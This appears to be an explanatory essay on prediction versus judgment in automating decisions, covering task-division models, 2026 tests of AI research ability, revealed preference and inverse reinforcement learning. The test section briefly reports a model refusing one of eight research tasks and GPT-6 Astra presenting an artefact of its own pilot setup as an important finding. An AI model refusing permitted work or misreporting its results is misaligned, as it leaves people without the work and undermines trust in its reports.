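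A company that wants to automate judgment can also arrange its work to produce the examples a machine needs to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the machine might offer predictions more often than it otherwise would, to make people consider alternatives, and at other times withhold predictions. In their model, noticing a hidden opportunity changes what a person does only if they have no prediction, so the machine can learn from that change only when it withholds one.

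### Which decisions stay with people?

Agrawal and colleagues extend their model from two states to N states to work out how people and machines might divide tasks. In states 1 to k, someone already knows the best action and has programmed a machine to take it. In states k + 1 to m, the machine can predict the state, but a person has to judge what to do. The machine cannot tell the remaining states apart, so the decision-maker chooses the safe default.

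Let μ₁ be the probability of state 1, μ₂ that of state 2, and so on. Let J = vR + (1 − v)S be the expected payoff once someone knows what the risky action would bring. The overall expected payoff is then

V = (μ₁ + … + μₖ)J + λ̂(μₖ₊₁ + … + μₘ)J + (μₘ₊₁ + … + μ_N)S

In the cabin weekend example, J is 8, a person who takes some time to judge gets 7.2 (with λ̂ at 0.9), and staying at home is worth 6. Now suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of weather instead of two.

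| | Programmed | Judged by a person | Default | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, m = 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.76 |
| k = 2, m = 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7.12 |
| k = 6, m = 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7.44 |

Better forecasts raise m from 5 to 8. In each of the three newly predictable kinds of weather, the person can replace a default worth 6 with a considered choice worth 7.2. They now have six kinds of weather to think about instead of three, so they gain more from thinking quickly. Raising λ̂ from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.12 to the expected payoff before the forecasts improve and 0.24 afterwards.

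Then somebody programs the best choice for four of those six kinds of weather, which raises k from 2 to 6. Each of the four gains 0.8, because the machine acts without the delay. Better prediction had given the person more kinds of weather to judge, but encoding these four choices leaves only two, fewer than at the start.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the first change could lead to the second. When better predictions lead people to use their judgment in new situations, others can study what they do and try to program it. However, the formula does not determine k, and Agrawal and colleagues leave modelling how judgment comes to be encoded to later work. The example therefore cannot be used to tell whether the extra work for people would last for months or decades.

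In practice, the states would not be equally likely. Agrawal and colleagues number them from most to least common and speculate that the common ones get programmed first, because people have seen them often enough to know what to do. If the two most common kinds of weather each had a 30 percent chance and the other eight had 5 percent each, a person who judged six kinds would be needed on only 30 percent of weekends. Further improvements in prediction would add rarer states to those already programmed.

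They also argue that the most complex tasks may be among the easiest to automate, contrary to the common view that people keep an advantage in complex work. If there were twenty equally likely kinds of weather, with k still at 2 and m at 5, the person would use the default on 75 percent of weekends instead of 50, and their judgment on 15 percent instead of 30. A machine can follow a default as well as a person can, although the results will be mediocre either way.

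The formula gives programmed states the full payoff of 8 because the programmer knows the best action. A machine that predicts someone's judgment will sometimes be wrong. Let a be the chance that it correctly predicts whether the person would enjoy the cabin in the coming weather. If they would enjoy it, a correct prediction gives them 10 and a wrong one keeps them at home for 6. If they wouldn't, a correct prediction keeps them at home for 6 and a wrong one gives them 0. Both cases are equally likely, so the average payoff is

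½[10a + 6(1 − a)] + ½[6a] = 3 + 5a

This reaches 7.2 when a is 0.84. The person should then let the machine decide because it saves them the delay, even though it gets their tastes wrong about one time in six. Someone who thinks faster, with a λ̂ of 0.97, should keep deciding for themselves until the machine is right about 95 percent of the time. If the machine is right less than 60 percent of the time, using it is worse than always staying at home. A machine can therefore take over slow, tedious judgments while it is still fairly unreliable, but it has to be much more accurate to replace quick ones.

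### Do people move up, or do machines take over everything?

Seth Benzell, co-host of the podcast Justified Posteriors, asked Goldfarb whether he expected AI to keep absorbing decisions until it makes all of them, in twenty years or so, or people to keep getting promoted to higher levels of judgment. Goldfarb said that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgment, and that people then "move up the stack".

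He credited this idea to Prat's comment on the 2019 chapter, but in the published comment Prat describes judgment as intrinsically different from prediction, a problem that no amount of data analysis can solve. Prat would use economic theory or qualitative research to answer the university's questions about its long-term goals.

At the bank, moving up could begin with an analyst who decides whether to approve each payment. Once a machine has learned to do that, someone still has to decide how many wrongly refused customers are as bad as one missed fraud. If the bank's aim is long-term profit, that is also a question of fact, which enough data on customers who leave after a refusal would answer. Someone then has to decide whether profit is the right aim, or whether the bank should also care about a customer's embarrassment at the till when it costs the bank nothing. Each time people settle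 a higher question, the one below it becomes something a machine can predict.

The higher questions are harder to learn from data because they come up less often. A large bank approves payments all day but may reconsider its aims once a decade. This supports the view that people will keep some judgments. But it also means far fewer people would make them, so even if Goldfarb is right, most of the analysts could not expect to move up to that work.

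A machine might also learn the higher judgments from sources other than one bank's decisions. Goldfarb suspects that large language models build some kind of model of the world from the huge amounts of text they learn from, though he knew of no rigorous work on the question. Such a model could include a good deal about what banks and their customers value. This is compatible with his argument that machines will always need people in order to know what people want. That argument requires human wants to remain the standard, and they could remain so even if people only supplied data about their wants and never made another decision.

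Goldfarb gave three reasons why machines may not learn to predict every judgment. There may never be enough data on some judgments, people's tastes can change, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. A bank that refuses a payment does not find out how the customer would have behaved if it had approved it. To learn from that case, a machine needs a model of how people behave as well as the records. Andrey Fradkin, the other host, objected that people have the same problem, and Goldfarb agreed. The third reason therefore limits how good any judgment can be, without giving people an advantage over machines.

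Agrawal and colleagues had already noted that rare events limit how well a machine can learn a person's judgment. Presidential elections, for example, happen only every four years, so even a machine trained on a person's judgment in every election would have few cases to learn from. Privacy has a similar effect, because when people withhold information, someone else has to use judgment to fill the gaps. Workers also have a reason to sabotage a machine's training if they know it will replace them.

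Employers would find such sabotage hard to detect. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues compare programming a machine with writing a contract, since both require specifying in advance what should happen in each situation. An employer who cannot specify a task well enough to program it cannot specify it in a contract either, and has to assess the work subjectively. An analyst could approve a few more doubtful payments than she thinks wise, and her manager would have no written standard to check her decisions against.

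People outside the organization may change their behaviour too. Prat points out that a consulting industry already studies universities' admissions criteria and advises applicants on how to meet them. If a university trains a system on its admissions officers' past decisions, it is using judgments of essays that were written to impress people. Once applicants know that a machine will read their essays, they will write different ones, and the university has no record of how its officers would have judged those. Prat concludes that an organization in this position needs an explicit model of how people will respond, because data on their responses cannot exist until it adopts the system. The university could also have its officers read some of the new essays each year and retrain the system on their decisions, but it would then still rely on their judgment.

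Some work that looks like judgment may become cheap without shifting responsibility for decisions. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes between evaluating something against a criterion, deciding which criteria matter, and authorizing an organization to act. Hill starts from Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns decisions with probabilities attached, for other software to use. If such evaluations cost almost nothing, a company that used to check one transaction in ten could check them all. Hill hypothesizes that companies would buy far more evaluation instead of just saving money.

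This resembles raising m in the economists' formula, because each transaction the software flags may need a person to decide what to do about it. But a person who receives many machine evaluations may have less information than it seems. Hill cites a study that used nine leading language models as judges and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. He also notes that companies can let software act alone when its confidence is above some threshold and pass the other cases to people. Whoever sets that threshold decides how much human judgment the company will use, perhaps without considering it an important decision.

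### Buying judgment from a vendor

Most organizations do not train their own models, so the judgment in their systems may come from another company. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that choosing a vendor means relying on it to know much of what matters. The buyer then has to decide how much to intervene. It could add guardrails that block the worst outputs, or try to make every output fit its own values. Some organizations are happy to leave this to the model's maker, while others think they have to adjust the model themselves.

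The fraud example shows what delegation can cost. Suppose a bank counts a wrongly refused payment as a loss of 1 and a missed fraud as a loss of 9, but buys a system whose vendor treated the two errors as equally bad. The system approves payments with a 15 percent chance of fraud, which the bank should refuse. Each approval costs the bank 0.50 more on average than a refusal would, even though the system's predictions are perfectly accurate.

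A bank could discover this only if it knew its own costs. Goldfarb advises organizations to decide which outcomes they want before they talk to any vendor, because otherwise the vendor will persuade them that its outcomes are the right ones. A person who hasn't yet judged the payoffs, like the weekender who has never thought about the cabin, has nothing to compare the vendor's choices with.

He described a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organization. Five years ago the man's job was to build tools. Now he has moved up to deciding which tools are worth having. Each week 20 or more people offer him a solution, and he picks one or two. Benzell remarked that it sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb thought that was a long way off, because the man knows which decisions his colleagues insist on controlling, where they might compromise, and who has the power to resist a change.

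Most of that knowledge is prediction by Goldfarb's definition, since how colleagues will react is a question of fact. It may be hard for an AI system to learn because so little of it is written down. But Goldfarb also mentioned changes that will make people very unhappy and that they have no power to resist. The man's decision about how much their unhappiness matters when they cannot stop the purchase is judgment in the narrow sense.

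### Two tests from autumn 2026

Research taste is a scientist's sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts choose experiments. It used eight AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences, each with a numerical score. Each participant, human or model, described an experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent ran it on a single processor and reported the result. The participant then designed the next experiment, and continued until they had used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours had passed.

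Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each task for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half the processor time to reach the same score. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the model refused one of the eight tasks. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

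In the economists' sense, most of this ability is prediction, though many people would have called it judgment. The score determines what every result is worth before the first experiment, so the researcher only has to predict which experiments will raise it. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, which they did not test. They also had a model classify 540 of the AI models' submissions to look for inventions. None of these submissions, and none of the experts', contained a component that was new to the literature.

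The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. Whether a gain is only noise is a question of fact, but how much processor time to use to find out is partly a matter of judgment, like the decision to walk outside and check for rain before turning off the sprinkler.

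The research organization Epoch AI tested whether models could do its work. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

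In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) and found that none met the employee standard. The six included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Only some of the failures were failures of judgment in the narrow sense. In the October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed the models under test too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It made a factual mistake when it reported this as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1, by contrast, received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, where an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. The examples contained the designers' judgment about what a chart should leave out, and the model failed to predict it.

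Epoch now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work. In the economists' model, this task has moved from the states that people judge to those that a machine handles. Hong and colleagues removed it from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so the published averages leave out a task at which the models succeed.

The two tests differ in their tasks and in how they define success, as well as in whether the model knows the goal, so they cannot show on their own that models do worse because they have to infer it. TasteVal compares models with the best expert on the same task, while Epoch compares them with a fixed standard. A smaller experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn changed only what the model knew about the goal. On four of their tasks, they told two older models that a hidden score existed, but not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0 fell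 from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both models nearly always responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about what the researchers were measuring, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. The experts knew how their work would be scored, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask them to repeat the tasks without that information, so we don't know whether they would have guessed better.

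## Can a utility function be worked out from a person's choices?

A machine that learns a bank analyst's judgment from her decisions is using revealed preference, the economists' term for inferring what people value from what they choose. The method works best for someone who always takes the action with the highest expected payoff and has correct beliefs about the states, but even then it cannot recover all of the utility function.

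### What choices leave out

The table shows the payoffs of the walker in the umbrella example when drizzle and downpours count as separate states.

| | Sun | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Gain from taking it | −2 | −1 | 8 |

The walker's choices depend only on the bottom row. If they came to love sunshine and both payoffs in the first column rose by 5, the gain from taking the umbrella in sun would still be −2, and they would make the same choices under every forecast. Their choices would also stay the same if every payoff were ten times as large. An observer can therefore learn the three differences only up to a common scale, which leaves two numbers. For this walker, getting caught in a downpour is 4 times as bad as carrying the umbrella needlessly in sun and 8 times as bad as doing so in a drizzle.

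With n actions and m states, there are nm payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes no choice, which takes away one number for each state, and the common scale takes away one more. The number left to learn is

nm − m − 1 = m(n − 1) − 1

This number is 2 for the umbrella decision with three kinds of weather, and 899 for a decision with ten actions and a hundred states. The bank has two actions and two states, so its number is 1, and that single quantity is the ratio between the costs of its two errors.

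An observer can work out these numbers from the probabilities at which the walker switches action. When the only possibilities are sun and a downpour, the walker starts taking the umbrella at a 20 percent chance of a downpour, which gives the ratio of 4. When the only possibilities are a drizzle and a downpour, the walker switches at one in nine, or about 11 percent, which gives the ratio of 8.

These two numbers are enough to predict what the walker will do under any forecast, but not whether they would be happier in a sunnier town. Moving there would change how often it is sunny, so the value of moving depends on how much the walker likes sunshine, with or without an umbrella, which can't be worked out from the umbrella choices.

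### How many choices does an observer need?

Much of revealed preference theory concerns only whether a person's choices are consistent with any utility function. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem gives a test for a finite record of purchases at known prices. A record fails if, for example, someone buys one basket when another is cheaper, and later buys the second when the first is cheaper. If the record passes, at least one utility function fits it, and usually many do.

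Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, worked out when more data would narrow these down to one. An experimenter offers a person pairs of alternatives, and the person picks one from each pair. Someone who is indifferent between everything could make any choices, so the experimenter has to restrict the preferences she considers. The main restriction is local strictness, which requires that if the person likes x at least as much as y, there are alternatives very close to x and y between which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference.

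The set of candidate preferences must also be closed, meaning that no sequence of candidates can approach a preference outside the set. If the questions eventually cover the whole range of alternatives, the experimenter can then take any candidate that fits the answers so far as her estimate, and her estimates will converge on the person's true preference.

Chambers and colleagues use the example of a person who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1 to show why closure matters. Suppose the experimenter never asks about 0. After any number of questions, the answers still fit someone who likes 0 as much as 1, likes some tiny number least, and prefers larger numbers from there upwards. Asking about an even smaller number only moves this least-liked number closer to 0. *Preference Identification* (2018), an early version of the paper, warned that large but finite datasets generally fail to approximate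 a preference closely, even when infinite data would reveal it perfectly.

People also make mistakes, so Chambers and colleagues choose the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest answers. This estimate converges on the person's true preference if they are more likely than not to pick the alternative they prefer from each pair. The experimenter does not need to know how often they make mistakes. *Recovering utility* (2023) extends this approach from preferences to utility functions for people who always prefer more to less.

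The guaranteed rate of convergence can be extremely slow. For lotteries over three prizes, and a person whose error rate stays safely below one half, the upper bound on the number of choices needed grows with the sixteenth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 65,536. The experimenter may need far fewer choices in practice.

*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) compares how much data different theories of choice require. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which a theory can fit every possible combination of answers. A theory with a low dimension is easy to refute, and an observer can learn to predict a person's answers to new questions from relatively few past answers.

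For expected utility, the dimension grows in proportion to the number of states, and 11 observations are enough to test the theory with 10 states. Choquet expected utility, in which a person's probabilities need not add up in the usual way, requires more than 250 observations for 10 states and more than 180,000 for 20. In the max-min theory, people consider several probability distributions and judge each action by whichever is worst for it. With three or more states, no amount of data guarantees that an observer can learn to predict their choices.

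Economists developed both of the more flexible theories because people often violate expected utility, for instance by avoiding bets with unknown odds. A theory that allows for more of people's behavior is therefore also harder to learn from that behavior. Basu and Echenique assume that people care only about the average amount of money they receive, so the observer has to learn only their beliefs. Learning an unknown utility function as well would require more data.

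Choices over time can be easier to learn. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) studies choices between streams of payments over T dates. It finds that the dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1 if people may discount each date in any way, but grows only with the logarithm of T for more regular kinds of discounting.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Even a long record of choices may reveal little if all the decisions were easy. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about how an official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different values may decide differently.

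Laidlaw and Russell study decisions between two actions with two possible states, like the bank's. Here the observer has to find the threshold, and the decisions that help most are those close to it. Suppose 1 percent of the bank's payments have a fraud probability between 9 and 10 percent, and another 1 percent have one between 10 and 11 percent. If the bank's threshold is 10 percent, an observer can locate it to within one percentage point after seeing at least one payment from each band. The number of payments they need to watch is

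m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

where ε is the precision, δ is the permitted chance of failure and p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. In this example, p_c ε is 0.01. For a 5 percent chance of failure, the observer needs about 369 payments. If each band contained only one payment in 10,000, they would need about 36,900.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better than this. If every payment were obviously honest or obviously fraudulent, p_c would be 0, and no number of decisions would reveal the ratio of costs.

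The method can still work when a person makes some kinds of poor decisions. Laidlaw and Russell imagine an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows that the doctor ignores everything else, finding the doctor's threshold takes no more decisions than before. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, the threshold can still be found under certain conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the precision. Knowing only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible is not enough, because doctors with different values could all fit that description.

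In all these cases, the observer knows the true probabilities and assumes that the decision-maker makes correct use of whatever information they consider.

### When the person's beliefs may be wrong

Suppose an observer finds that a bank refuses every payment with a true fraud probability of at least 10 percent. To infer the bank's values from this, the observer must also know what fraud probability the bank assigns to a payment when the true probability is 10 percent.

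| The bank's estimate of the risk | Believed probability at the threshold | Cost of a missed fraud, in wrongly refused payments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 9 |
| Double the truth | 20% | 4 |
| Half the truth | 5% | 19 |

The last column follows from the threshold formula. All three banks behave identically, so watching more payments will never tell them apart.

A machine that only has to predict the bank's decisions can ignore this problem, but it matters for one that is supposed to use accurate predictions to make better decisions on the bank's behalf. Suppose the machine assumes that the bank's beliefs were correct and adopts the ratio of 9, when the bank really doubles every risk and has a ratio of 4. The machine will treat the bank's mistake as a preference and go on refusing payments with a 15 percent chance of fraud. By the bank's own values, approving such a payment is better,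 because it has an expected cost of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, compared with 0.85 for refusing it.

In Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, an episode of Justified Posteriors, the behavioural economist Alex Imas says that economists have traditionally assumed people hold correct beliefs about their options. Suppose an economist infers how patient people are from the loans they take out. If the borrowers do not understand what a contract will require them to repay, their choices may reflect that misunderstanding instead of impatience. Imas credits the economist Charles Manski with a remedy, proposed in 2004, of asking people what they believe and using their answers instead of assuming their beliefs are correct.

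Imas and his coauthors measured people's beliefs in experiments with simple gambles. Each experiment compared two lotteries over ten equally likely states. One lottery paid much more in a single state, and the other paid slightly more in the remaining nine. The researchers asked participants for the expected value of each lottery and paid them for correct answers. Many answers were wrong. When the researchers put these mistaken beliefs into the model, choices that had looked strange became consistent with ordinary expected utility.

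For example, suppose one lottery pays $50 in one of ten equally likely states and $10 in the other nine, for an average of $14, while another always pays $12. An economist who sees someone choose the safe $12 might conclude that the person dislikes risk. But someone who cares only about the average would make the same choice if they thought the risky lottery paid $11 on average.

A model can predict choices well without settling which explanation is right. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that in several laboratory datasets, economic models predict how people value lotteries almost as accurately as flexible machine learning does. But a standard expected-utility model assumes that people perceive probabilities correctly. If they don't, their misperception will be counted as part of their attitude to risk.

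Asking about beliefs works best when somebody can check the answers. Researchers can reward participants for calculating a lottery's expected value correctly, but a bank that refuses a payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent, so it is harder to reward an analyst for estimating the risk correctly. People may also state one belief and act on another. Imas acknowledged that beliefs and preferences can affect each other. His host, Andrey Fradkin, was unsure whether the brain contains either, although he finds the distinction useful for modelling behaviour.

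Another way to separate beliefs from values is to change the payoffs by a known amount. Suppose the costs of the bank's two errors add up to $100 in each case, and a regulator considers two penalties.

| Estimate of the risk | Cost of a wrong refusal | Cost of a missed fraud | Threshold now | With a $10 penalty per wrong refusal | With a $100 penalty per missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $10 | $90 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
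| Double the truth | $20 | $80 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Half the truth | $5 | $95 | 10% | 27% | 5% |

The $10 penalty distinguishes the three banks because it triples the cost of a wrong refusal for one of them and raises it by only half for another. The $100 penalty lowers the threshold to 5 percent for all three, so the experiment works only if the penalty is well chosen. It also depends on the bank understanding the penalty, treating it like any other loss and continuing to misjudge fraud by the same factor.

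Beliefs can be harder to correct for when people form them from distorted experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. For example, someone who remembers half of their bad restaurant meals as good will think that a restaurant that is good 60 percent of the time is good 80 percent of the time. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person in a town where that restaurant really is good 80 percent of the time and every other restaurant also serves half as many bad meals. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the two people's choices cannot do better than chance at telling which one is biased.

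An observer who can intervene may do better. A person with confirmation bias discounts bad results more heavily the more they expect good ones. If their favourite restaurant serves them a long series of bad meals, an unbiased person will eventually stop going, but someone with strong confirmation bias will probably keep going. Biechy and colleagues calculate how long the series must be to distinguish the two at any chosen error rate.

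The test can fail to detect a fixed bias. A person who overlooks some good meals but never mistakes a bad one for a good one will respond to a series of bad meals just as an unbiased person would. Another drawback is that somebody has to give the user bad results on purpose. It is still unknown whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias.

### Inferring rewards from a series of actions

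In the umbrella and fraud examples, each decision stands alone. A driver who turns left also determines which roads will be available next, so the turn may reflect the driver's destination rather than a preference for that street. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what someone is pursuing from a series of actions like these. It looks for a reward function, which gives the payoff of each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that function and trains a system to collect the most reward over time.

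Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for working out a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions usually make the same behaviour optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but nothing in the data shows that people's real rewards have this property.

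Later methods assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and computer scientists separately developed closely related versions of this model. With m situations and n actions, fixing one action's reward in each situation leaves m(n − 1) rewards to learn. This is one more than in the umbrella calculation, because the assumed size of people's random variation sets the scale of the rewards.

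Rawat and Rust point out that a trivial reward function still fits the data perfectly. In the standard version of the model, an observer can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a driver turns left 80 percent of the time at a junction and right otherwise, the rewards are log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right. These rewards reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly, but they also imply that the driver would turn left just as often if the roads led somewhere else.

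Researchers often estimate preferences in order to predict what people will do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars and used them to simulate taxes that the country had never tried. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Some predictions of this kind are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so the ambiguity does not always matter.

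The largest published application of the method that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The function only has to lead to good routes, so it does not matter if other functions fit the data equally well.

Observing the same person in different conditions narrows the set of possible reward functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that the ambiguity essentially disappears if the observer sees behaviour under the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. For example, watching a driver before and after a bridge closes can help show whether they were heading for the shop or just liked the road by the river. Amin, Jiang and Singh study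 a version of the problem in which a machine acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the machine surprises the person by choosing badly, the person demonstrates what they would have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low.

These results rely on a correct model of how people turn their rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no such model will ever be completely right outside very narrow domains. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral towards risk, but extensive evidence contradicts both assumptions. They noted in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had done little to find out how much such errors matter.

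Existing studies suggest that wrong assumptions about a person's behaviour or options can matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, although the errors shrank as the models improved. Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. If someone walks in the rain because they don't own an umbrella, an observer who assumes they left one at home will conclude that they don't mind getting wet.

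Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions under which the standard models are robust to such errors. Their results cover people who always act optimally and two kinds of people who choose better actions more often than worse ones. All these models assume that a person's way of choosing is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes that assumption, because someone who is still learning which actions work best for them may make early choices that are weak evidence of what they want.

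### When the person may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation (the person's policy, π), so more data could not help.

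An explanation of the policy π has two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skills, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every reward function is compatible with a person's observed policy π. For any reward function R, the observer can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. In that case, the person might want anything and be unable to act on it.

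They then show that any explanation has an equally good opposite. Let −R be the reward function with every sign reversed, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its reverse. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who perfectly maximizes R therefore behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimizes −R. At a 25 percent chance of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 8 to the walker and leaving it is worth 7.5 on average, so a maximizer takes it. With the signs reversed, the values are −8 and −7.5, so a minimizer also takes it. The maximizer hates getting wet, while the minimizer loves it but always chooses the action that will make them least happy.

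An observer who is wrong about a person's reward function could do great harm. Building on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, there is some reward function for which the gap between its result and the best possible result is at least half as large as the gap could ever be. The machine cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the evidence.

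Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, a principle called Occam's razor. This principle may not rule out the walker who tries to be unhappy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward function | What the person would be like |
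|---|---|---|
| Always follows π, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Hates what they do and always picks the worst option |

The proof has two steps. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy π, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π and can't be much simpler than it. A program that already contains π needs only a few more lines to build each of the three pairs in the table, so none of them is much more complicated than π. All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity.

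A sensible explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to separate the person's wants from their mistakes. It would need to include, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so the policy alone does not determine which behaviour reflects wants and which reflects mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally, noting that a formal definition of a sensible explanation would probably solve the original problem.

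Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). These results depend on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest program, but they would already need to know which explanation was sensible. Considering the programs' running time does not help either.

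The ambiguity here is worse than in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would eventually narrow down their rewards, but this may not work when the person's rationality is unknown, because π already includes what they would do in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confident play, that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

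If Alice were a computer program, we could look inside to see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chance of winning, but we would have to trust that the parts labelled "cards" and "behaviour" really represent those things. With a human Alice, most people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. That would usually work, but only because they assume that people who know the facts tend to act in line with what they want.

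### What the missing assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". People regularly agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for machines to infer the rest.

Chambers and colleagues assume only that a person is more likely than not to choose what they prefer. Even this weak assumption rules out one of the most absurd explanations of the person's choices, that they are a perfect minimizer who never chooses what they prefer.

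The assumption fails, however, when someone makes the same mistake consistently. The bank that overestimates every risk by a factor of two and has a cost ratio of 4 should approve any payment with a true fraud probability below 20 percent. Instead, it refuses all those between 10 and 20 percent, so it is wrong every time in that range. An observer who relied on the assumption would become increasingly confident that the bank's ratio was 9.

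More detailed assumptions can account for particular biases. Researchers have modelled people who discount the near future too steeply or plan only a few steps ahead, and have used these models to infer wants and biases together. If the model is right, a consistent mistake is treated as evidence about the bias rather than as a preference. Skalse and Abate also discuss attempts to learn the model of behaviour from data, but Shah and colleagues found serious practical difficulties with this approach. The training data would have to include cases where someone already knew what the person wanted.

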